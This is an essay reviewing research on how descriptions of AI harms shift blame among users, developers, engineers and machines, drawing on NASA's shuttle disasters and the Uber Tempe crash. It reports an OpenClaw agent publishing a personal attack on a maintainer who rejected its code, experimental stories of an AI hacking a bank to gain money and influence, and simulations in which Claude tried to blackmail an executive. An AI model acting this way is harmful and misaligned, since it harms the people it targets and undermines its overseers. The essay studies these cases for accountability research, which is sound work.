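Most of this work treats the barriers as things that better rules could remove. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try, until the arrangement itself changes. It identifies nine categories of such conditions, based on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. Several resemble Nissenbaum's barriers. The additions include agents that start further agents, oversight that weakens as developers leave and models change, and employees who are responsible on paper but have no authority to intervene. Another is that some practitioners never encounter the standards that apply to them, which came up in 20 interview passages but in none of the papers.

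Nguyen and colleagues turned the conditions into 20 questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular programming library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. For more than a week, nobody could identify who was running the agent. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with it.

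They found 17 of the 20 conditions in this case, which is a high score, but they had chosen what they consider the most autonomous agent on public record. "No one to blame" is too strong a description of the incident, because somebody had set the agent running and could have prevented the attack. That person may have felt terrible about it, even though no one could identify them. According to the framework, new rules or incentives could in principle change most of the conditions. The main exception is that an AI system cannot experience punishment or remorse, and the proposed remedies for that include making humans liable regardless of fault.

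### Which excuse goes with which framing?

Each framing of AI risk makes some of these excuses easier to reach than others.

| Framing | What an engineer might tell herself | How the harm stops being hers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious-actor | I build for honest customers. A criminal did this. | Another culprit |
| Rogue-system | Nobody could have known it would do that. | The computer as scapegoat, or the responsibility gap |
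| Dramatic-failure | My system is nothing like that. | Distancing by difference |
| Structural | If I had refused, somebody else would have done it. | Compelling circumstances |
| Negligence | Everyone skips that test. | Comparison with colleagues |

None of the experiments described above varied the explanation of an AI failure, so these pairings are only plausible guesses. The gun industry provides a good precedent for the malicious-actor row. Bandura quotes a trade-group executive who said that manufacturers design weapons for "the good guys", and that if criminals get hold of a gun, "it is not the manufacturer's fault". New York City still sued manufacturers for negligent marketing and distribution. It alleged that they oversupplied shops in states with lax gun laws, knowing that people would resell the guns to criminals and juveniles elsewhere. The criminals' role did not settle whether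 the manufacturers were also responsible for making guns so easy to get. A similar question applies to a developer who releases a model without checking how easily people can misuse it.

People can blame a rogue system for a harm only if the system seems to have acted by itself. One researcher on AI regulation told Nguyen and colleagues that the science-fiction idea of an autonomous, conscious system is harmful because it distracts from real harm. However, this framing should make an engineer who trains such systems feel more responsible, since their behaviour is what she works on.

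In 2006, the safety researchers Richard Cook and David Woods described distancing by difference, in which people respond to an accident elsewhere by listing how their own equipment, staff and procedures differ, and conclude that it has nothing to teach them. In the case Cook and Woods studied, staff at a factory knew of a chemical fire at a plant abroad but considered that plant too different from their own for its fire to matter. Their factory then had a similar fire. Differences are very easy to list when the failure is dramatic. An engineer who maintains a customer database and has never connected anything to a power grid is correct that her system cannot black out a country, but she would be wrong to conclude that it cannot do serious damage to anyone.

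The structural excuse has some influence on how people judge others. Wu and Gerstenberg, in *If not me, then who*, model judgements of responsibility on the assumption that people imagine a replacement and ask whether the outcome would have been different. If any engineer at the firm would have skipped the test, the outcome would probably have been the same.

### What the negligence framing leaves open

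When a report describes an engineer skipping a test, her colleagues cannot blame a criminal or a runaway machine, but they still have several other excuses.

"Everyone does it" is probably the most tempting excuse, because the law defines negligence by what a reasonable person would do. An engineer may decide that skipping a test is reasonable if everyone she respects skips it. If a group does this for long enough without consequences, its members may stop seeing it as a shortcut, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance. The engineer can also say, perhaps with some truth, that her manager wanted the release on Friday, that her reviewer should have caught the problem, or that all software has bugs.

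Her colleagues can avoid feeling responsible in a different way, by deciding that she is unusually careless. *A Tech Blame Game*, an essay from the New England Board of Higher Education (NEBHE), notes that finding a "bad guy" preserves the belief that harm comes from "rogue or reckless agents". Blaming a reckless engineer preserves that belief as well as blaming a hacker does. The company that built the AI agent may be even more relieved, because once everyone agrees that she should have tested it, few people will ask why it deleted the records. The negligence framing would then have put her in the moral crumple zone.

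Darley and Latané noticed the same reaction to bystanders who fail to help. Commentators called these people alienated or dehumanised, and so avoided the thought that they might not have helped either. The two psychologists hoped that people who understood why bystanders hesitate would find it easier to overcome their own hesitation. If they were right, a report on the deleted records should explain why a careful engineer would have skipped the test that day. Her colleagues could then see that they might have done the same, although the explanation would also give her a better excuse.

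## Does the description of an AI harm change whom people blame?

A report on the lost database could accurately begin with either "An engineer deleted a customer's records with an AI agent" or "A customer's records disappeared overnight". Experiments on other kinds of accident suggest that people who read the first sentence would blame the engineer more. Experiments on AI give less reason to expect this, partly because most of them changed the events as well as the wording.

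### Fires, costumes and car crashes

In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar described experiments in which people watched television news about problems such as poverty and crime. Those who saw reports about a particular person or incident tended to hold individuals responsible, including poor people for their own poverty, while those who saw reports about general trends and policies were more likely to hold society and government responsible. The effect was stronger for some problems than for others. If AI failures follow the same pattern, people who read about the engineer and her skipped test will blame her, while people who read about how firms test their agents will blame the industry.

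A much smaller change in wording can also affect blame. In *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability* (Fausey and Boroditsky, 2010), people read about a woman who accidentally started a restaurant fire. They blamed her more, and wanted her to pay more, if they read that she had toppled a candle than if they read that the candle had toppled. Another of the paper's three studies used the 2004 Super Bowl, where the singer Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television. People who read that he tore her costume wanted him to pay about 53% more than people who read that the costume tore. The wording affected even people who had watched the video.

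Blame can also affect the wording. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants watched an event and then described it themselves. Those who thought the person had acted on purpose were more likely to use a verb that presented the person as the doer, and those who used such verbs tended to demand more money for the damage. So a journalist who writes that the engineer deleted the records may already blame her.

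Traffic reports are closer to the database case, because several parties could have prevented the harm. Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019), in *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*, gave people one of three reports of a car hitting a pedestrian. One focused on the pedestrian, one focused on the driver, and one also described the road and other crashes. Focusing on the driver reduced blame on the pedestrian by 30%, according to *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a tip sheet for journalists by the cycling group BikePGH. The third report helped readers see other causes and made them more willing to support crosswalks and lower speeds. This is some evidence that a structural framing can lead people to support remedies, and not only to excuse those involved.

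In *Hey Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims* (2019), Goddard and colleagues also addressed details that are true but unfair, advising journalists who mention that a pedestrian was outside a crosswalk to check whether there was one to use. Similarly, a reporter who writes that the engineer skipped the test should find out whether her firm had given her a copy of the database to test on.

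### A criminal's order and a machine's choice

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, wrote stories that closely match the malicious-actor and rogue-system framings. In most of them, a man called Henry Brown uses a popular AI system, which breaks into hundreds of accounts at a bank. The bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. British and American participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame every party fully.

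About 160 people each read one of three versions. In the first, Brown orders the AI to break into the accounts. In the second, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack the bank. In the third, he just mentions his political ambitions, and the AI concludes that money would increase its own influence. A later experiment, with 159 people, added the company that developed the AI.

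| What participants read | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hack | 86.7 | 47.4 | Not asked |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 | Not asked |
| The AI chooses to seek money and influence | 49.4 | 73.2 | Not asked |
| The user orders the hack, and the developer had ignored a known danger | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
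| The AI chooses to hack, and the developer had not tested it properly | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

Participants blamed Brown most when he ordered the crime, and blamed the AI most when it chose the crime on its own. But they blamed an AI that sought influence no more than one that took a vague instruction much too far. The more alarming kind of rogue-system story may therefore have little extra effect, at least on blame.

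The facts differed as well as the wording, so these are not quite framing effects. The experiment shows that people distinguish a criminal from a machine that goes too far, but not that two reporters could lead readers to blame different culprits by describing the same hack in different ways.

Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles and found that participants blamed the AI, but blamed a human more for the same decision. When an AI told Brown to make money and he decided to hack the bank, participants gave him 93.9 points of blame, 20 more than they had given the AI for that decision. When the AI ordered him to hack the bank and he obeyed, he received 87.1 points and the AI received 57.3.

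### A company that knew and a company that had not checked

The developer's scores are the most interesting for practitioners. In the story where Brown ordered the crime, the company released the AI to get ahead of its competitors, even though its own tests had shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them. In the story where the AI chose the crime, the company had not done enough security testing, and experts said it could have anticipated the failure with proper tests. The first company was reckless, and the second was probably negligent, which is a lesser fault.

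Participants blamed the two companies about equally (77.8 and 82.2; the difference was not statistically significant, *p* = 0.29), although they thought the company with the worrying test results was better able to foresee the harm (80.8 versus 61.7). The company that had tested too little received more blame than the AI that chose to rob the bank, and that difference was statistically significant.

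The experiment cannot show whether a criminal user reduces blame for a developer, because the user's conduct and the developer's fault changed together. If a criminal user took ten points of blame off the developer and ignoring a known danger added ten, the two companies would receive the same score even though both facts had mattered. To separate the two effects, Carro and Lagnado would have needed two more stories, one with a criminal user and an undertested system, and one in which the AI chose the crime and the company had known of the danger.

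Adding a developer to the story reduced blame for Brown. When he had only asked for money, his blame score was 49.7 without a developer and 36.4 with one, even though the version with a developer also said that he had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The AI's score did not change significantly. People seem to have shifted some blame from Brown to the developer but not from the AI, although they could have given each a score of 100.

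Something similar happened without a new culprit in the last experiment, where participants read that the AI consisted of a language model, which planned the hack, and a separate tool, which carried it out. Brown's score for asking for money fell from 49.7 to 28.2. This is closer to a pure change of description, since explaining how an agent works does not make its user less careless. But Carro and Lagnado compared people from two separate experiments, whose stories also differed in small ways, so the comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups. If the effect is real, a technically accurate report could reduce blame for a careless user just by naming more components.

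### Thinking machines and catastrophes

Critics of AI journalism often object to sentences in which a model "thinks" or "decides", partly because such language might draw attention away from the people responsible. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tested this with 815 Americans, who answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages about it. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Other groups read similarly contrasting texts about recommendation systems, which choose what to show people online.

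The human-like wording made almost no difference. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on whether AI would match human teachers. For the responsibility of developers and deployers, the results were about six times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had an effect of a plausible size. A small effect could still exist, or build up over years of reading such articles.

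Fausey and Boroditsky reworded the accident that participants judged, whereas the AI researchers reworded general articles and then asked everyone about the same unrelated incidents. This difference may explain why the AI results seem to conflict with the toppled-candle results. The AI researchers did not test whether people blame an engineer less when they read "the agent deleted the records" than when they read "the engineer deleted the records with an agent". That experiment would be cheap to run.

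Another 97 people read about catastrophic AI risks. Their reading included parts of the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulations in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive. Afterwards, these readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, but they ranked the responsible parties much as before. Developers and deployers had an average rank of 1.96 before the reading and 2.01 after it, where 1 is most responsible and 3 is least. The evidence that rankings did not really change was moderate for developers and deployers and for users, but inconclusive for the AI itself.

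This is modest evidence against the worry that talk of extinction makes the public forget who is responsible for ordinary harms. Participants mostly judged ordinary incidents, such as a chatbot giving a restaurant customer the wrong opening hours or a business report containing costly mistakes. Nobody asked them who would be responsible for a catastrophe, and their answers to that question might well have changed. They also judged different incidents before and after the reading, so a slight difference between the two sets could have hidden a slight change of opinion.

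The loss of confidence in testing may matter more for practitioners than the unchanged rankings do, because someone who starts to doubt that tests prevent harm has less reason to care when one is skipped. But these readers were members of the public, and an engineer who tests software every day presumably has firmer views about what tests can do.

### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

A company might hope that the more people blame its AI, the less they will blame the company. The mock-jury experiment described earlier is relevant because Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had jurors divide 100 points of fault twice, first with the AI on the list and then without it.

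Of the 190 jurors whose answers on both of their cases passed the researchers' checks, 69 (36%) blamed the AI in at least one case. About 40% of answers in the case of an author's leaked manuscript blamed the AI, slightly more than in the data-loss case, but under 10% did in the case of a harmful weight-loss plan. Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the one in the story, which fits the finding that human-like language has little effect.

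One juror's answers about the manuscript show why it is hard to measure where the AI's share of fault went. The juror first gave the victim 10 points, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. After learning that the AI could not bear fault, the juror gave the victim 12, the deployer 47 and the user 41, and explained that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility".

Whether some of the blame missed the deployer depends on what the deployer ought to have received. If a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, the deployer should have taken all 15 points and ended with 55. It ended with 47, so 8 points went elsewhere. But the juror may simply have wanted to keep the three parties in the same proportions as before. Their original shares add up to 85, so each must grow by the same factor to make 100:

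new share = old share × 100 / (100 − the AI's share)

For the deployer this gives 40 × 100 / 85, or about 47, which matches the juror's figure. By this measure, none of the deployer's share of the blame went elsewhere.

This is why the experiment's two overall figures differ so much. Some of the AI's blame did not go to the deployer in 73% of the answers by the stricter measure and in 27% by the proportional one. The 27% figure excludes two answers that gave the AI all 100 points, since they left no proportions to preserve. The researchers also ignored very small deviations, to allow for rounding.

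Both yardsticks have some basis in law. The stricter one resembles the rule that makes employers liable for what their employees do, and the more lenient one resembles the usual American way of dividing the share of someone who cannot pay. A reader who thinks a company should answer fully for its product will find the 73% more relevant. The 27% is better evidence that jurors actively turned against a user or victim. Another juror who started with the same figures cut the deployer's share from 40 to 30 and raised the victim's from 10 to 25, which no proportional rule can explain.

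Even so, Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI as an option both times. Some jurors may have changed their minds simply because they thought about the case again. Including the AI on the first list may also have led people to blame it.

Later in the experiment, some jurors changed their account of the case along with their verdict. The researchers had taught them rules with thresholds at which a small change in fault could greatly change what the victim received. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold. One juror raised the deployer's share of fault from 10 to 51 points, exactly the level at which the deployer could have to pay for everyone. The juror explained this by assuming that the deployer had assured the user that the manuscript would be safe, though the case contained no such assurance. A few examples can't show how common this is, but they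 suggest that people sometimes decide whom to blame first and adjust their account afterwards.

### Blame for the past and duties for the future

When people can rate each party separately, they may blame an AI without blaming its developer any less. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,153 people in total. In the first, an AI system rejects a woman named Taylor for a programming job. In the others, a hospital's AI decides that Taylor does not need urgent care, despite symptoms of a serious illness. After eight hours, Taylor either receives medication or dies. The AI gives no reason, an acceptable reason, or a discriminatory one, such as Taylor being a woman.

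The discriminatory reason increased blame mainly for the developer, and Taylor's death increased it mainly for the hospital. In the two hospital experiments, the kind of reason accounted for roughly 6 to 7% of the variation in blame for the developer, and the death for 2 to 3%. For the hospital, the death accounted for 7 to 8% and the reason for 1 to 2%. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it could control, since the developer decides how the system reaches its decisions and the hospital decides whether to rely on it. The death still increased blame for the developer somewhat.

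One part of the third experiment came close to testing the rogue-system framing. Some participants read that the hospital's AI had learned which patients to put first without explicit rules from its developer. This barely affected how much control they thought the developer had, and it had no clear effect on blame. The sentence may have been too weak to change anyone's mind, but if the framing worked as critics fear, participants who read it should have blamed the developer less.

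People's existing views of machines mattered more. Some participants wrote that software cannot be blamed, and gave the AI almost no blame. Others said that the AI had made the decision, and blamed it nearly as much as they blamed the humans. This second group also blamed the developer slightly more than the first group did. But the evidence is mixed on whether people who blame an AI more blame humans less. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Minjoo Joo in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable.

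Lima and colleagues also asked who had a duty to make sure that the decision was correct. As in their earlier experiments on bail decisions, participants assigned more of this duty to the humans than to the AI. Neither the discriminatory reason nor the death had an overall effect on these answers in the first two experiments, and the effects in the third were small. So the changes that made people angrier at a developer did little to change what they expected of it. This counts against the claim about framing, which mostly concerns what practitioners think they ought to do next.

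### From readers to engineers

Describing an AI harm as the work of a criminal user or a runaway AI does not seem to make the public blame the developer less. Readers who strongly blamed the user or the AI still rated the developer's blame at around 80 out of 100. The one clear exception is when people must divide a fixed amount of fault, as juries often do. Critics who think these stories excuse the industry may be right about how the industry sees itself, but experiments on the public give them little support.

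These experiments can't establish what engineers feel, because their participants were mostly members of the public. The study of human-like language excluded anyone who had a computing degree or had taken a course in AI. An engineer would read the bank story differently. She might blame the company less because she knows that tests often miss such failures, or more because she knows that a competent team would have run the test in an afternoon.

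As in the survey of experts, the "developer" here is an organisation. The company in the bank story released a dangerous system to beat its competitors. Most of its engineers would not have made that decision, so one of them could give her employer 100 points of blame and herself none. Public blame could still affect her indirectly, for example if her employer fears a jury and gives her more time for testing.

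Finally, the participants had read that millions of dollars disappeared and that, according to experts, proper tests could have anticipated the loss. An engineer deciding whether to run a test doesn't have this information, but she does know that the test takes a day, that her manager wants the release, and perhaps that the last ten releases went well without it.

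## What did studies of disasters find about routine shortcuts?

An engineer whose last ten releases went well without a full test has some evidence that the test is unnecessary. NASA's staff had the same kind of evidence, because space shuttles had returned from all 24 earlier flights. On the next flight, on 28 January 1986, *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

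### The first explanation of *Challenger*

Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but rubber stiffens in the cold, and the night had been freezing. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended a delay, but managers overruled them.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident blamed a flawed decision-making process. The usual explanation was that managers, under pressure to keep to the launch schedule, had knowingly broken safety rules. Sociologists call such a manager an amoral calculator, someone who weighs the gain from a violation against the harm it may do and commits it anyway.

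The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with a similar suspicion. In *Theorizing disaster*, she recalls that her own mistakes led her to find mistakes in the documentary record and develop a different account. For example, she had mistaken NASA's waivers of launch restrictions for violations before learning that waivers were official procedure. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) concluded that managers and engineers had followed NASA's rules and sincerely believed that the launch was safe.

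### How damage became normal

The shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings at all. When it did so on an early flight, engineers studied the damage, decided that the joint could tolerate it, and approved the next flight. Vaughan found that NASA went through the same five steps again and again:

1. An O-ring came back damaged, or a test gave a worrying result.
2. Engineers and managers officially recorded a possible danger.
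3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. Engineers and managers officially accepted the risk.
5. NASA launched the next shuttle.

At each review, engineers compared the new damage with what the previous review had accepted, rather than with the original design, which allowed none. If a ring came back with a slightly deeper burn and nothing worse had happened, they came to consider that depth normal. The limit kept moving without anyone deciding to move it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

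In *System Effects*, Vaughan gives three reasons why the warnings did not seem urgent. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by flights with less or none, so the latest fix seemed to have worked. Others were weak. In January 1985, after a shuttle had stood on the launch pad through three exceptionally cold nights, gas got past the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second. Engineers thought Florida was unlikely to be so cold again, and they never got around to collecting better temperature data. Finally, damage became so frequent that it seemed to show the joint was working as predicted.

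NASA grounded the shuttles, sometimes for months, when a fault could obviously destroy one. This is evidence that its managers didn't simply put the schedule ahead of the astronauts' lives.

The night before the launch, 34 people discussed the cold by telephone. Thiokol's engineers did not want to launch below 53°F (12°C). They knew that the worst leak had followed the coldest nights, but they had no test results to show how cold was too cold. NASA's managers expected them to prove that the flight was unsafe, although engineers normally had to prove that a flight was safe. Thiokol's managers withdrew to confer, voted without the engineers, and reversed the recommendation. When a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. Some engineers with useful information had kept quiet from the start because they assumed that others had better data, much as Darley and Latané's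 students could assume that somebody else had gone for help.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared launching with known problems to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the second shuttle disaster, rejected the comparison as hindsight. A person playing Russian roulette knows he may die, whereas NASA's staff judged one flight at a time and thought each was safe. Feynman's comparison implies recklessness, while the board's description is closer to the lesser fault of negligence, provided that a careful engineer would have noticed the trend.

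### The same pattern before *Columbia*

In January 2003 a piece of foam insulation broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch and made a hole in the left wing, which it hit at about 500 miles an hour. Sixteen days later, as *Columbia* returned, hot gas entered through the hole and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven astronauts.

The design had not allowed for falling foam either, yet foam may have come loose on every flight. NASA replaced damaged heat-resistant tiles so regularly that it budgeted for the replacements, and its managers came to regard foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a piece of foam, the largest so far, struck a booster. Managers gave that strike a lower priority than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for corrective action until after *Columbia*'s flight. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for satellite pictures of the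 wing. Managers wanted them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which was almost impossible without the pictures.

After *Challenger*, NASA moved or retired the managers involved, rewrote procedures and created a central safety office. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the causes of the earlier institutional failure "have not been fixed". Budget cuts had shrunk the safety staff again, those who remained depended on the programme they were supposed to check, and the schedule was as tight as ever. The 87 flights since *Challenger* without a major accident had made the shuttle look reliable. Before each launch, all the responsible parties signed a review, which in the board's view left no one accountable. The board insisted that individuals must answer for what they do, but it did not think that replacing them would solve NASA's problems.

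The second accident is good evidence on that last point, because a largely different group of people made very similar mistakes. It is weaker confirmation of Vaughan's theory, because she helped write the board's report. She recounts in *NASA Revisited* (2006) that she joined the board's staff and wrote a chapter, and according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents. But the history of the foam does not depend on her interpretation, and she had predicted another accident in the last paragraph of her 1996 book.

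### Other explanations of disasters

The sociologist Charles Perrow had offered a bleaker theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In some systems, the parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and events follow one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow argued that small failures in such systems will sooner or later combine into a disaster, however careful people are. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and the operators, faced with contradictory readings, misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor. Extra safeguards may make things worse by adding complexity, so Perrow thought society should give up some technologies.

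He did not think *Challenger* was an accident of this kind, since engineers had seen the danger and warned of it. He later objected that Vaughan had put too much weight on culture and too little on managers' power. The telephone conference supports both views, because the managers believed the shuttle was safe to fly and only they could vote.

In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained the drift towards danger with little reference to what people believe. In his account, an organisation can fail by losing money, exhausting its staff or having an accident. Managers change the work to save money and employees change it to save effort, and together these changes move the organisation towards an accident. People often can't see how close they are to one, because skipping one of several safeguards usually has no visible effect. On Vaughan's theory, the engineer whose agent deleted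 the customer's records would have come to think the test unnecessary, whereas on Rasmussen's she might have known it mattered but not had time to run it.

The British psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by the people doing the work, such as the skipped test, and others are weaknesses that designers or managers left earlier, such as overly broad permissions or a missing backup. His model gives more people something to look after than Perrow's does. But the defences may not be independent, because the deadline that made the engineer skip her test could also have made her reviewer rush.

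Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant to learn why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. Staff there look hard for small failures, report them, and let whoever knows most make urgent decisions, whatever their rank. The Columbia board found that NASA had moved the other way, deferring less to expertise and more to hierarchy. A good record can mislead researchers too, however. The political scientist Scott Sagan showed in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that America's nuclear forces, which had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, had come close to disaster several times.

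These theories explain why accidents happen but offer little evidence about whether anyone feels responsible. After a failure, an engineer would probably take the most comfort from Perrow's theory, which implies that some accident was bound to happen, and the least from the high-reliability research, which suggests that colleagues elsewhere manage to prevent accidents.

### Negligent people who follow the rules

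Vaughan's findings complicate the negligence framing. She writes that NASA's staff were convinced that by following all the rules they had done everything possible to keep a mission safe. Someone who believes this and hears that negligence causes disasters will probably picture a person who ignores rules. Vaughan also reports that even after *Columbia*, many people at NASA saw no parallel with *Challenger*, distancing themselves from an accident at their own agency.

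People can follow accepted practice and still be legally negligent. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no reliable radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. An accusation of negligence can therefore be correct even if the people accused sincerely don't recognise themselves in it.

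One answer is to name the practice. An engineer can more easily deny that she is negligent than deny that her team has skipped the same test ten times in a row. NASA's reaction to the *Columbia* report gives this some support. The board's criticism of NASA's culture was vague. According to Vaughan, the agency's leaders did not know how to act on it, and many employees thought it wrongly condemned parts of NASA that worked well. The board's recommendations on how to organise safety were specific, which made them easier to act on, and NASA began designing a new safety centre before the report was out. But this was the wrong kind of centre, and the kind the board wanted was controversial inside the agency.

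Naming a practice is not enough if people also give a reason to accept it. NASA's reviews had mentioned damaged O-rings for years. A description might have worked if it had said that the original design standard allowed no damage and that NASA had since accepted damage on flight after flight.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

The 2018 crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, was described in both ways. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when an Uber test car hit her while driving itself. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that the probable cause was the failure of the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone.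 If she had been watching, she would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering and prevent the crash.

The NTSB also found that an inadequate safety culture at Uber's self-driving division had contributed to the crash. It supported this finding with specific practices, most of which the company changed after Herzberg's death.

| Before the crash | Afterwards |
|---|---|
| One operator in each car, down from two a few months earlier | Two operators |
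| The car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking switched off during self-driving tests | Both left on |
| A one-second delay before hard braking, and no emergency braking just to soften an unavoidable crash | No delay, and braking even if it only softens the crash |
| Software that did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk | Software that allows for it |
| Supervisors who rarely watched the videos of operators | A camera that alerts operator and supervisor when the operator looks away |
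| No safety division or dedicated safety manager | An independent safety department |

The company had plausible reasons for several earlier practices. A new tablet had simplified the second operator's work, and using one operator allowed more cars on the road. The braking delay gave the software time to discard false alarms. Engineers switched off the factory-fitted system to avoid possible radar interference, a more ordinary reason than the fear of looking bad that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe. But each decision removed a safeguard, until the company was relying on one person to stay alert while watching a machine that seldom failed. The NTSB pointed out that people are very poor at that task. Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times.

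This pattern fits Rasmussen's and Reason's accounts better than Vaughan's. NASA's staff followed elaborate procedures, whereas Uber's division had few and enforced them unevenly, so the word "negligence" suits Uber better than it suits NASA. Uber banned operators from using phones and caught 18 of them doing so in less than a year, but it checked the videos only occasionally. Its policy was to drug-test operators, but it never tested Vasquez, even after the crash.

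The crash is also limited evidence that naming a practice leads people to change it. Uber made most of these changes by December 2018, almost a year before the NTSB published its findings. By then, the crash had killed someone, and Uber had been suspended from testing in Arizona, undergone an outside review and met with the investigators. Any of these events might have been enough to prompt the changes.

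Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous*, 2019). Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county's attorney, Sheila Polk. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain why.

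Vasquez, accused of negligent homicide, pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation. In NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in* (2023), the prosecutor says that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber put her in the car alone, a crash was bound to happen eventually. If Vasquez was a moral crumple zone, the people she shielded from blame included the engineers who had worked on the braking delay.

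### Are AI laboratories drifting?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's theory to the companies that build the most advanced AI. They argue that four conditions behind past disasters are all present there:

- **Pressure to produce:** companies race one another, so people who want to delay a release have to justify the delay.
- **False assurance:** when a model causes no disaster, developers treat this as evidence that the next one will be safe too.
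- **Structural secrecy:** Vaughan's term for the way an organisation's divisions keep a danger from the people who could act on it. A safety team may find a problem that never influences the decision to release.
- **Weak outside oversight:** companies largely write, run and enforce the tests that are supposed to restrain them. Barkett and colleagues compare this to Boeing, whose own employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf.

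These conditions are plausible, but Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no "smoking gun" showing that standards have slipped. Safety researchers have resigned in protest and companies have rewritten their safety policies, which could mean that standards are eroding or that companies are learning. They propose testing this by comparing the timing of successive policy versions with events. The changes should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, and should loosen the rules after competitors act if standards are eroding.

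The comparison is weakest where AI has no equivalent of the O-ring specification. NASA's engineers could measure a burn and compare it with what the design allowed. Nobody has a comparable specification for how a large model should behave in every situation, so it is often unclear what a laboratory would be deviating from. Barkett and colleagues reply that this makes matters worse, because whatever companies do becomes the standard. They may be right, but an industry that never had a strict standard differs from the people in Vaughan's theory, who had one and lost sight of it.

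It works better for rules that a company has already written down, including at firms that use AI but don't build it. Suppose the engineer's firm requires a trial on a copy of the database before an agent works on the live one. The first time she skips the trial, she watches the agent closely. By the eleventh time, she is answering email instead of watching, and a new colleague assumes that the firm normally skips the trial. Her ten successes may be weaker evidence than they seem, because the eleventh job may be quite different.

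Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies have an advantage in employing many people who study and openly discuss how their systems could fail. But NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 despite having a presidential commission's report on the earlier Challenger disaster.

Barkett and colleagues write that organisations drift this way "not through negligence or malice", which could make an engineer feel excused. But they also recommend that companies record safety objections and answer them in writing, and require new evidence that each more capable system is safe, whatever the record of the last one. An engineer can ask for either measure without accusing anyone, including herself, of negligence, so she has less of an excuse.

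## What happened when medicine stopped blaming error on bad doctors?

Medicine is probably the best-documented case of a profession changing how it explains its failures. Until the 1990s, doctors mostly blamed errors on the carelessness or incompetence of whoever made them, which is close to the negligence framing. Reformers then promoted the structural explanation that badly organised hospitals lead competent people into mistakes. This is almost the reverse of what Krueger wants for AI. The reformers thought that clinicians already heard too much about personal fault, and that this made them hide their errors.

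### From bad doctors to bad systems

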